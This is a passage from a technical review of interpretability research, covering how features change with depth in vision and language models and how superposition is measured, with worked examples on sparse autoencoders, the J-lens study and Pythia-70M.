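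Some of the early features also resemble those in convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues found curve detectors near the start of the supervised model. They tested them with artificial curves, as Gorton had, and found that the detectors together covered all orientations. They also linked latents across layers into circuits, in which line detectors feed into curve detectors.

Sampling error is unlikely to hide a large shift with depth, because if a category truly made up 20% of a layer's latents, a random sample of 200 would usually put it between about 14% and 26%. The annotators' judgement is a bigger concern. The researchers cross-checked each other's annotations, but they describe only the interpretability ratings as blind. The displays also included the images' class names, which were especially informative for late layers. An annotator who sees that a latent's top images all belong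 to one class of dog has a strong reason to call it an object feature, even if the latent responds to a texture that those dogs share.

Human labels favour features that are easy to name, and the dip in the middle layers shows where this bias distorts the results most. Kim and colleagues report that middle-layer latents were often abstract and hard to interpret, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing points of a scene. These features are hard to place on a scale from "colour" to "dog". A vanishing point is arguably more abstract than a dog's nose. If so, abstraction doesn't simply increase towards the output. Late layers may be easier to interpret partly because they are close to the output, at least in a classifier trained on categories that people have named.

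The objection does little to weaken the evidence for the two ends of the hierarchy. Colours and animals are both easy to name, so a preference for nameable features wouldn't by itself put colours early and animals late. It is much less certain which features the middle layers hold.

### Position and persistence

Some features, such as those for position, don't fit on a scale from low to high level. Kim and colleagues searched for position latents by measuring how much information a patch's position gives about whether a latent is active there. In the early layers, they found latents that respond to particular rows, columns or single patches, whatever the image contains. Together, the position latents covered the whole image.

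Position features are hard to assign a level because a feature such as "in the third row" describes a location in the image, not a property of the dog that is simpler than "has fur". The information comes from a position code that the model adds to each patch before the first layer. In deeper layers, position latents had more diffuse patterns, and some combined position with content, such as one in the fourth layer that was active on the left side of objects. Position features therefore change with depth, but this change is separate from the progression from colours to objects.

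A second complication is that low-level information can survive into late layers. Transformers carry it forward in the residual stream, and ResNet50 has similar connections that add the input of a group of layers to its output. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied what this does to features. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, about five times as many as it has neurons, and checked how early in the network a linear probe could read each one. They defined the complexity of a feature z as

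K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(ℓ, z), summing over the n layers

where I(ℓ, z) is the amount of information about z that a linear probe can extract from layer ℓ. A feature that is readable from the start has low complexity, while one that becomes readable only at the end has high complexity.

The 10,000 features ranged from simple ones, such as colours, lines and blurred backgrounds, to more complex ones, such as ears, curves and structured objects. Colour features were readable throughout the network, and Fel and colleagues conclude that simple features largely bypass the main sequence of layers through the residual connections. All the features came from the penultimate layer, so that layer must hold both low-level and high-level features.

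This seems to conflict with the near absence of colour labels in the last layers of the vision transformers. The explanation may be that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled what each MLP adds to the residual stream, and a late layer would not have to add colour if the stream already carried it. The claim that later layers represent higher-level features would then be true of what those layers add, but only partly true of their activations, which would also contain lower-level features such as colour.

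The complexity measure also does not always match human categories. Fel and colleagues list grass and sky detectors among the simple features because they behave much like colour detectors, whereas Kim and colleagues give sky as an example of an object. Both choices are reasonable, but an early latent for blue sky would support the hierarchy under the first classification and count against it under the second.

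The measure is biased because Fel and colleagues assume that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. A layer might instead hold a feature in a form that only a non-linear decoder can read well, like the two features that shared one dimension in the earlier example. Some features with high complexity scores could therefore be present in much earlier layers than the probes indicate.

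### Features that change layers during training

The results so far describe finished networks. Fel and colleagues also applied their measure throughout training, and found that the features with the greatest influence on the model's decisions became readable at earlier and earlier layers.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, looked for this kind of movement in a small vision transformer with 12 layers and 192 dimensions. They trained it for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and repeated the experiment on a version with ten broad classes. Their method has four steps:

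1. At many points in training, train a separate sparse autoencoder with 960 latents on each layer.
2. Choose a latent from one layer and epoch as a reference, and record its activation on every test image.
3. Look for it in every other layer and epoch. One way is to apply the reference autoencoder there, and another is to find the most similar latent in the autoencoder trained there. Similarity is the correlation between the two rankings of the images, and the higher of the two scores counts.
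4. Discard weak similarities and compute, for each epoch, the average layer at which the feature appears, weighted towards layers with higher similarity.

A feature's drift is its average layer at the end of its active life minus its average layer at the beginning. For example, a feature split equally between layers 8 and 9 at the beginning and between layers 6 and 7 at the end has a drift of 6.5 − 8.5 = −2. Järve and colleagues count a feature as having migrated if it moves by more than one layer and isn't spread widely over the network.

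Most features that migrated moved to earlier layers. At most about 4% of the features from any reference point on ImageNet moved deeper, and in the regions with the strongest movement the average drift was about 2.5 layers towards the input. Most of the migration happened early in training. The deeper layers settled first, and the early layers never became as stable.

An edge effect could explain part of the drift, since features in the last layer can only move to earlier ones. But on ImageNet, the movement towards earlier layers was strongest for features found in the early layers, which an edge effect would push towards later layers. These features were apparently most detectable in later layers at first. Fel and colleagues found the same direction of drift using linear probes on a convolutional network, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of the matching procedure.

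"Movement" here means a change in where a feature is easiest to detect. The matching can mistakenly pair latents for different features. For example, a latent for green and a latent for Granny Smith apples would rank some images similarly. Most latents are also inactive on most images, so the rankings contain many ties at zero, and Järve and colleagues acknowledge that these ties can distort the correlation.

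Järve and colleagues sorted their latents into those specific to one class, those shared by a few related classes, and the rest, and found no notable link between a latent's type and its migration between layers. This makes it harder to infer a feature's level from its layer, because we would expect different types to migrate differently if level alone determined a feature's position. The mix of types did change over training, with class-specific latents rising from about 8% of the latents compared after the first epoch to 33% at the end. Features from the first layer also spread over more layers during training, as we would expect if the residual stream carries them forward.

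In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders at all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, mainly to compare latents with ImageNet's category tree. The study's main limitation is that it covers only the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final classification. They found little latent activity in the earlier layers. Kim and colleagues included the patch tokens and found many interpretable latents in the early layers of a smaller DINOv2, so the early features were probably in the patches and had not yet reached the class token.

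When a feature seems to move to an earlier layer, the model may therefore have learned to compute it sooner, or attention may only be copying it to the class token sooner. Järve and colleagues can't tell which without tracking the patch tokens. They also used a single small architecture with supervised training, and did not repeat the runs with different random starting weights.

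## What features do the layers of language models hold?

An image classifier turns pixels into categories, but most current language models take in tokens and predict the next one, so they start and end with particular words. Their features might become more abstract all the way to the output, or might become more abstract and then return to particular words near the output.

### What counts as low-level in text

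Characters, tokens, punctuation and fixed phrases are at a low level of abstraction. A topic, a writer's intent or a relation such as "is the opposite of" is at a high level because it can stay the same when every word changes.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses this idea to sort latents into levels. A language model reads ten texts on which a latent is strongly active. It assigns level 1 if a single surface rule explains at least eight of them. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, markup, local syntax and named entities. The model assigns level 2 if a single concept best explains at least six texts, and level 0 if no rule covers six.

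Whether to include named entities is debatable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The English examples they list for it all contain the bridge's name, so the rule would probably put it at level 1. But the latent is also active on pictures of the bridge, which no rule about spelling can explain, although they trained the SAE only on text. A feature's activity on other languages or images is therefore better evidence of abstraction than a label based on examples in one language.

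### Words, patterns and passages in BERT

Much of the early work on depth in language models was on BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Researchers trained probes on it that detected parts of speech, names and grammatical dependencies well. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) objected in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that such probes can find only structure researchers already have in mind, and make it hard to tell where the model learned it.

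They used dictionary learning instead, the family of methods to which sparse autoencoders belong. Yun and colleagues called the directions it finds factors and learned a single set for all layers of a 12-layer BERT, which let them follow one factor through the network. A factor's importance at a layer was the average of its 1,000 largest activations there. They then sorted factors into three levels:

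- **Low-level** factors peaked in early layers and usually picked out one sense of a word. One responded to "left" in every sense at layer 0, mostly to "left" meaning "departed" at layer 2, and only to that sense at layer 4.
- **Mid-level** factors mostly peaked after layer 6 and responded to patterns within a sentence, such as a run of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets.
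- **High-level** factors responded to patterns over a longer stretch, such as a phrase that occurs twice or the opening of a biography.

Some of these interpretations held up well in tests. The activation of the "left" factor at layer 4 distinguished the verb "left" from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech (96.5 against 96.3 out of 100 on a score combining precision and recall). When the researchers replaced the favourable adjectives in one sentence with unfavourable ones, the activation of the adjective factor fell only from 9.5 to 8.2, while it was zero on an unrelated sentence with a quotation mark. The factor evidently responds more to the pattern than to particular words.

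However, depth separated only the early factors from the mid-level and high-level ones. Those two levels had similar importance curves, so Yun and colleagues told them apart by reading examples.

Their figures for individual mid-level factors also suggest that abstraction and extent don't always increase together. They measured the share of each factor's top 200 examples that fitted its description. For unit conversions, the share was zero at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. For "something unfortunate happened", which covers deaths, fires and illnesses, it was 94% at layer 4. Misfortune is surely more abstract, but a single word is often enough to indicate it, while a unit conversion spans several tokens. These are selected examples, but they fit a rise in extent across layers better than a rise in abstraction.

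Low-level factors also persisted into the last layers, with gradually weaker activations.

### Stages of processing

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied models that predict the next token. They used GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, which had 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
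2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features from context.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components together turn those features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove features that no longer help and settle the prediction.

Attention patterns support the first stage, since heads in early layers give more weight to the previous five tokens than later heads do. For the next two stages, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. During the second stage, these predictions barely moved closer to the model's final prediction, although earlier studies had found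 that probes for places and dates improve quickly in these layers. From about the middle of the model onwards, the predictions converged on the final one, and neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens became common. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumbered those that raise it.

This is good evidence that the second half of these models increasingly works on predicting the next token. The evidence that features become more abstract in the first half is less direct. Lad and colleagues describe a shift from shallow syntax to richer meaning, but they take this claim from earlier studies.

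Other experiments by Lad and colleagues suggest that any hierarchy in the middle layers is loose. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining the model. Predictions typically kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting. If each middle layer needed the finished output of the one before it, swapping should have done much more harm. The stages are also averages with fuzzy boundaries, and Lad and colleagues expect the model to process particular kinds of token in more individual ways.

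### Latents tied to particular tokens

Open sets of sparse autoencoders now cover every layer of some models, so researchers can compare latents by depth without training their own. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked only at weights, not at the text on which latents are active. Let r be the direction in the residual stream that a latent's encoder reads, and d the direction that its decoder writes. For a token with embedding e and unembedding vector u, they computed

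input score = ⟨r, e⟩

output score = ⟨d, u⟩, after the rescaling that the model applies before its output

Tokens with high input scores for a latent tend to activate it, and the latent makes tokens with high output scores more likely to come next. Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. The name is confusing in a study of hierarchy, because a latent that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" clearly qualifies, while a latent for sarcasm probably would not.

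In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents that passed on input scores was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share that passed on output scores was near zero at the start and rose steadily to over 50% at the last layer. In the two Gemma models, the share that passed on output scores followed a U-shape across the layers, with high values at both ends and an average of about 25%. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the output score also captures latents that recognise input tokens. Llama has separate matrices, and its early peak appears in the input scores while its late peak appears in the output scores.

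The exact percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one reference layer, but moderate changes to the cut-offs preserved the shape. They also removed 100 passing latents per layer, one at a time, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a passing latent changed the score of that latent's top token more than removing a non-passing latent of matched size did.

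This is strong evidence that the early and late layers of these models hold many token-level latents, but weaker evidence that the middle layers hold abstract ones, because a latent can fail the test for other reasons. Liu and Deng found that latents' influence on the next layer's attention pattern peaks in the middle layers, so some of the failing latents may route information without representing a concept.

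A latent can also pass the test and still be fairly abstract. One at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, about two thirds of the way through the model, promotes "your" and words for "your" or "you" in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. The latent is tied to particular tokens, but they don't share a spelling.

### Features shared across languages

If abstraction peaks in the middle, features shared across languages should be most common there. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work that divides processing in multilingual transformers into an input phase, a concept phase and an output phase, which is the order we would expect. Templeton and colleagues found many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages. Others respond both to examples of an idea and to discussion of it, such as insecure code and text about insecure code. But the researchers trained only on the middle layer,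 partly because they expected abstract features there, so their results don't show whether such features are more common there than in other layers.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, provides evidence on both the depth of features and their causal role. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and it answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the intermediate layers, their method also detected the English words "big" and "bigger". When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". The English-aligned representations therefore helped produce the Chinese answer.

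### The 2026 global-workspace study

The method behind this experiment, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for directions that would make the model produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final residual stream at that position and later ones. The matrix of derivatives ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t describes the shift. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

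J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, over all t and all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction might lead to the word "spider" on one prompt only by accident. A general tendency to produce the word remains after averaging.

So each token gets one direction per layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions overlap, and the researchers describe them as a subset of the model's superposed features. They use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space explains at most 10% of the variance of a layer's activations.

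#### Where the J-space holds concepts

The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. They found three regions:

- Before about layer 38, the readings were mostly noise.
- From about 38 to 92, they named concepts that were often neither in the input nor about to appear in the output.
- After about 92, they switched to the next token.

In one test, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" across a range of layers, and "fruit" and "imagine" also appeared at intermediate depths. In the last layers, the top reading was "edly", the rest of the word.

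They also measured how often the top reading stayed the same across nearby tokens. This rate was close to chance in the early layers, high in the middle layers and close to chance again in the final layers. Because the rate measures how much text a reading covers, it is direct evidence that extent rises and then falls, at least within the J-space.

The lack of concepts in the early layers is less certain, because the lens may fail there. To check the boundary without the lens, the researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and placed the mixture in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word at about that depth, but not that concepts are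 absent before then.

#### What the interventions changed

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it unlikely that the swap worked only because the spider direction encoded part of the answer "8".

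The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part succeeded in 61% of trials, while swapping the outside part succeeded in 28%. When they kept the outside swap from changing the J-space, its success rate fell to 6%.

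The J-space does not hold all abstract information. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same layers must therefore represent the language in at least two ways, one that the model uses to answer questions about it and another that it uses to write.

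Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a wide band of layers had a similarly selective effect. Accuracy fell to near zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

The study takes its name from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when many brain processes can use it. Its findings about depth don't depend on whether that comparison is apt. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary they wrote after exchanges with one of the researchers. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the detailed results by layer come from Anthropic's own models.

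### When do the layers turn towards the next token?

The studies of next-token models all find that the last layers shift towards the output, but they differ on how deep in the model the shift happens. Lad and colleagues place it about halfway through. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents that match output tokens rises throughout the model. In Sonnet 4.5, the sharp change comes only after about 92% of the depth.

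Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens also gradually improved at predicting the next token throughout the middle region, before its accuracy jumped at the end. The residual stream can hold a developing prediction alongside the concepts that led to it, so prediction can begin early even if abstract content lasts until late layers. The models also differ greatly. Lad and colleagues only studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might use more of its layers for concepts.

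Some of the steady climb in Llama could also come from a change in the directions the model uses to represent information, rather than a change in the level of its features. The logit lens and Liu and Deng's output score both compare a layer directly with the unembedding. If the model represents the same information in different directions at different depths, both will miss token-level features in the middle layers and find them more easily near the end. The J-lens corrects for this on average, which may be why its change is more sudden. But at the final layer the J-lens is identical to the output by definition, so its readings have to end on the next token, and only the location and sharpness of the switch are empirical findings.

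The evidence still fits a rise and then a fall in abstraction across the layers better than a steady rise. But the fall is in which features are prominent or newly added, since abstract features can persist in the residual stream. The middle layers also aren't purely abstract. When the researchers compared SAE latents with the J-space, only a small fraction aligned with it, and the rest mostly represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

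### Do written labels distort the level of a latent?

Some descriptions of latents suggest that abstraction keeps rising with depth instead of falling in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) sorts latents specific to English by layer. The descriptions mention punctuation, function words and parts of words at layers 0 and 2, phrases and idioms at layers 4 and 8, and lists, styles and dialogue at layer 15.

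A bias in the labels could produce the same pattern. A language model that labels latents usually sees the text on which a latent is active, not the latent's effect on the output. For example, Liu and Deng found a latent at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B that makes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" more likely. A labeller that sees only the preceding text might describe such a latent as "food storage", mistaking a prediction of a few words for a topic. This error would be most common in late layers, where such latents are most common, and it would hide a fall in abstraction. Liu and Deng criticise activation-based labels as broad summaries of text that occurs together, but they did not test whether the labels make late latents seem more abstract.

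*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct check. It trained one SAE on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had both people and GPT-4o sort 100 of the SAE's latents into low-level, high-level and undiscernible. The overall shares were nearly identical, which supports the totals but doesn't show that people and GPT-4o agreed on individual latents. If both put 60 latents in the first group, 30 in the second and 10 in the third, but chose them independently, their totals would match exactly, yet they would agree on only about 46 of the 100 latents (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). People and GPT-4o also read the same contexts, so they could make the same mistake. The SAE covered only the layers between a quarter and three quarters of the model's depth, which leaves out the last layers, where the bias would matter most.

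The choice of categories may matter more than the choice of labeller. The same study gives a latent for units of weight, such as "pound" and "kilograms", as an example of a low-level latent, and one for the pattern "more [X] than [Y]" as an example of a high-level latent. This makes sense if level means how much text a latent covers, because the pattern covers more. However, the rule in *Beyond Token Scale* would probably classify the pattern as local syntax and the units of weight as a concept, which would reverse their levels.

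The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* guards against some bias by hiding which SAE a latent comes from and telling the labeller not to accept a shared topic as an explanation. But its thresholds may favour concepts in borderline cases, since a surface rule has to explain eight examples and a concept only six. Yun and colleagues had a method that could measure extent without labels. They hid random words in a passage and estimated how much each one contributed to a factor's activation. They used this to help interpret individual factors, but applying it to random samples of latents from every layer would show whether late latents depend on more text than early ones.

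## How much superposition does each layer hold, and how is it measured?

Most of the evidence so far concerns the level of features. Testing whether the *amount* of superposition changes with depth requires measuring it at each layer. Some measures work only when researchers know the features' directions, as in toy models. Others estimate the features first, and they differ in how they estimate them and what they then count.

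### When the directions are known

The simplest measure is the number of dimensions per feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the direction of a represented feature has a length of about 1, and that of an ignored feature has a length near 0. The squared lengths therefore add up to roughly the number of represented features, which gives

dimensions per feature = m / (‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²)

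Two opposite features that share one dimension have 1/2 of a dimension each, and five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions have 2/5 each. When Elhage and colleagues made features rarer, the number of dimensions per feature tended to stay near 1 and then near 1/2 instead of falling smoothly.

An average can hide differences between features. Feature capacity, which Shi and colleagues trace to Scherlis and colleagues, gives each feature its own value:

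Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², summing over every j, including i

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps of one feature with all five (itself included) are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. They add up to 2.5, so the feature's capacity is 1/2.5, which is again 2/5.

The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, however many features it has. Two perpendicular features have a total capacity of 2, and so do the five pentagon features. Measuring superposition therefore requires looking at the individual capacities, which show whether features share dimensions.

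Both measures depend only on the directions, so they don't show whether a later layer could read the features. The packing degree accounts for this by counting the recoverable overlapping features per dimension. Suppose the pentagon features are on or off, independently and with the same probability p. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 2/5 on each feature, whatever p is, so the packing degree for linear decoders is 0 at any tolerance below 3/5. A ReLU decoder with a suitable threshold makes no errors when at most one feature is on, so the packing degree for such decoders is 5/2 if the features are rare enough.

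An unrestricted decoder succeeds even with features that are often active. The five features have 32 on-off patterns, and only two of them, all on and all off, produce the same activations (h = 0). At p = 1/2, the decoder would therefore have an R² of 15/16. But it would need exact activations and something like a look-up table, and the next layer of a network probably couldn't do the same.

Without a limit on precision, a layer's width doesn't bound how much an unrestricted decoder could recover. If each of the layer's m coordinates lies between −R and R and a decoder can distinguish steps of size δ, Shi and colleagues give a limit of (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable messages. For studying what the network can use, a linear map followed by a ReLU seems a more sensible decoder than an unrestricted one.

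Shi and colleagues also define a superposition benefit, which is the reduction in error compared with the best perpendicular arrangement of the same width. Take the two on-off features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The best perpendicular arrangement stores one feature and guesses the average of the other, at a cost of p(1 − p). With the best possible decoder, the benefit of sharing is

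p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.09 to about 0.02. At p = 1/2, it does not reduce the error, although the directions overlap just as much.

### Sparse probing

None of these measures applies directly to a trained network, where the directions are unknown. Gurnee and colleagues instead chose features in advance and collected labelled examples of each. They then trained sparse probes on these examples. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only k neurons from a layer. If a probe with k = 1 can separate French text from other text, the layer may have a neuron dedicated to French. If accuracy keeps improving as k increases, the feature is spread over several neurons.

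They ran such probes for more than 100 features in ten categories, across the seven Pythia models. The contrast described earlier, between word sequences packed together in early layers and dedicated context neurons in middle layers, comes from these experiments. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, although individual features changed differently with size.

k measures how well a feature lines up with individual neurons, so it can be high without superposition. Perpendicular features that are rotated away from the neurons also need several neurons each. The early-layer evidence for superposition is stronger than a high k alone, because Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the neurons involved respond to many unrelated sequences.

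The method also can't count the features in a layer, since it covers only those that somebody has labelled. The contrast between early and middle layers is therefore a difference in how they represent particular kinds of feature, and it could hold even if both had the same number of features per dimension.

Much of the later work uses sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels and produce candidates for all the features in a layer at once. Researchers can therefore try to count the features in a layer.

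### Effective features

Bereska et al. (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose such a count. They train an SAE on a layer, or take an existing one, and record how active each latent is over a large sample of inputs. The share of latent i is its average activation divided by the total for all latents:

pᵢ = E|zᵢ| / Σ E|zⱼ|, summing over every latent j

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

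F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the observed activation shares. It equals D when all D latents have the same share, and it is close to 1 when one latent has nearly all the activation.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four latents, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + ⅛ ln 8 = 1.75 ln 2

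so F = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36, or 1.68 effective features per neuron. Bereska et al. define superposition as a ratio above 1, so this layer would qualify.

The exponential of entropy is one of several diversity measures that ecologists use to count species. Others give different results for the same shares. Counting every active latent equally gives 4, while the inverse of the sum of squared shares gives 2.91. Bereska et al. prefer entropy for its mathematical properties, such as its link to optimal compression, but these properties don't guarantee that the result is the number of features a network represents.

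The weighting is a particular problem for measuring superposition because it gives the least weight to rare features, which can share dimensions most easily. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions represents 201 features, and one of them accounts for half of the total activation while the others share the rest equally. The number of effective features is √800, or about 28. The ratio of effective features to dimensions is then 0.28, far below the threshold for superposition, even though the layer represents about twice as many features as it has dimensions.

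### The same measures on two small layers

The ratio of effective features to neurons can exceed 1 even when the network's own features don't overlap. A latent with a ReLU can't be negative, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs two latents for a quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, a two-neuron layer might represent two such quantities in perpendicular directions, so that they don't overlap, with each usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1. A well-trained SAE could have four equally active latents, one for each sign of each quantity, which gives four effective features, or two per neuron.

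The table compares the pentagon with this layer when the layer's directions are rotated 45° away from the neurons. In both, the features are rare and equally active. The last row uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

| Measure | Five features in a pentagon | Two perpendicular features |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per feature | 0.4 | 1 |
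| Capacity of each feature | 0.4 | 1 |
| Packing degree, any decoder | 2.5 | 0 |
| Neurons needed to read a feature | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Effective features per neuron | 2.5 | 2 |
| PCA directions | 2 | 2 |

Only the first three measures clearly separate the two layers, and they all need the true directions. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) points out that PCA finds no more directions than there are neurons and forces those directions to be perpendicular. PCA therefore can't separate the two layers, and it would give the same answer for five features or fifty.

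The second layer arguably has four features, because "hot" and "cold" are different properties even if a network represents them as opposite ends of one direction. The correct ratio would then be 2. An SAE can't show which count is right, because it splits the quantity in two either way. The effective number of features is best read as the number of channels the SAE uses to describe the layer.

### Tests on networks with known features

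Bereska et al. tested the measure on 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each compressed 20 features of decreasing importance into five neurons, and the features ranged from almost always active to almost never active. The test had two steps:

1. Calculate a reference value for the amount of superposition directly from the toy model's weights.
2. Train an SAE with 40 latents on the model's activations, and calculate effective features from the SAE alone.

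The two values had a correlation of 0.94. Another measure, based on weight size, did as well as entropy on the toy models' own weights but failed on the SAEs' weights, where it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the reference values were between 1 and 4.

The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that effective features can rank simple networks by superposition. It is weaker evidence for the absolute numbers, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

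The choice of SAE can produce errors of this kind. In a second test, small networks with 64 neurons learned to determine whether the number of ones among four chosen bits was odd or even, for three different sets of bits. Bereska et al. varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, apparently because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. With a penalty of 10, most features disappeared.

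A plateau doesn't identify the right penalty for a network whose features are unknown, although it is reassuring. The ordinary training objective doesn't help much in choosing the dictionary size either. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) observed that optimising only for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. Bereska et al. therefore recommend comparing networks or layers under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

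Some models show no superposition by this measure. Bereska et al. applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, after compressing their activations into progressively fewer dimensions. The models used about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than that, the number of effective features fell with the number of dimensions, and the models eventually stopped working. The ratio of effective features to dimensions never exceeded 1, probably because these tasks need most features on most inputs, so the features are not sparse enough to share dimensions. Changes in training, such as adding dropout or adversarial examples, also affect the measured superposition.

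Hierarchies cause a problem that these tests don't cover. Suppose a layer has a feature for "animal" and features for ten equally common species, and every animal belongs to exactly one of the species. If the SAE learns all 11 features and they activate with equal strength, "animal" has half of the total activation, each species has a twentieth, and the number of effective features is √40, or about 6.3. But an SAE can also describe the same activations with ten species latents that each include the "animal" direction. These latents have equal shares, so the number of effective features rises to 10, even though the SAE has no separate latent for "animal".

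Bereska et al. acknowledge that the measure works best when features form a flat set and gets worse as they become more hierarchical. If layers differ in how hierarchical their features are, as we would expect of early and late layers, some of the difference in effective features between them may come from this error.

### The profile of Pythia-70M

The most direct attempt to measure superposition by layer in a language model is Bereska et al.'s analysis of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They used existing SAEs for three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, or 64 per dimension. They sampled 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, by which point the estimates had levelled off.

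The number of effective features rises in the early layers to a peak at MLP 1, the second MLP. It falls through the middle layers, rises again, and falls at the end. MLP outputs have the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest.

The size of the peak is uncertain because Bereska et al. report it inconsistently. The body of the paper gives about 21,000 active latents at MLP 1, corresponding to 5,600 effective features, but the caption of the profile graph gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The body also gives the ratio as 20, which fits 10,000 (10,000/512 ≈ 20) but not 5,600 (5,600/512 ≈ 11). The journal's record of the paper shows no correction, so there is no good reason to prefer either figure.

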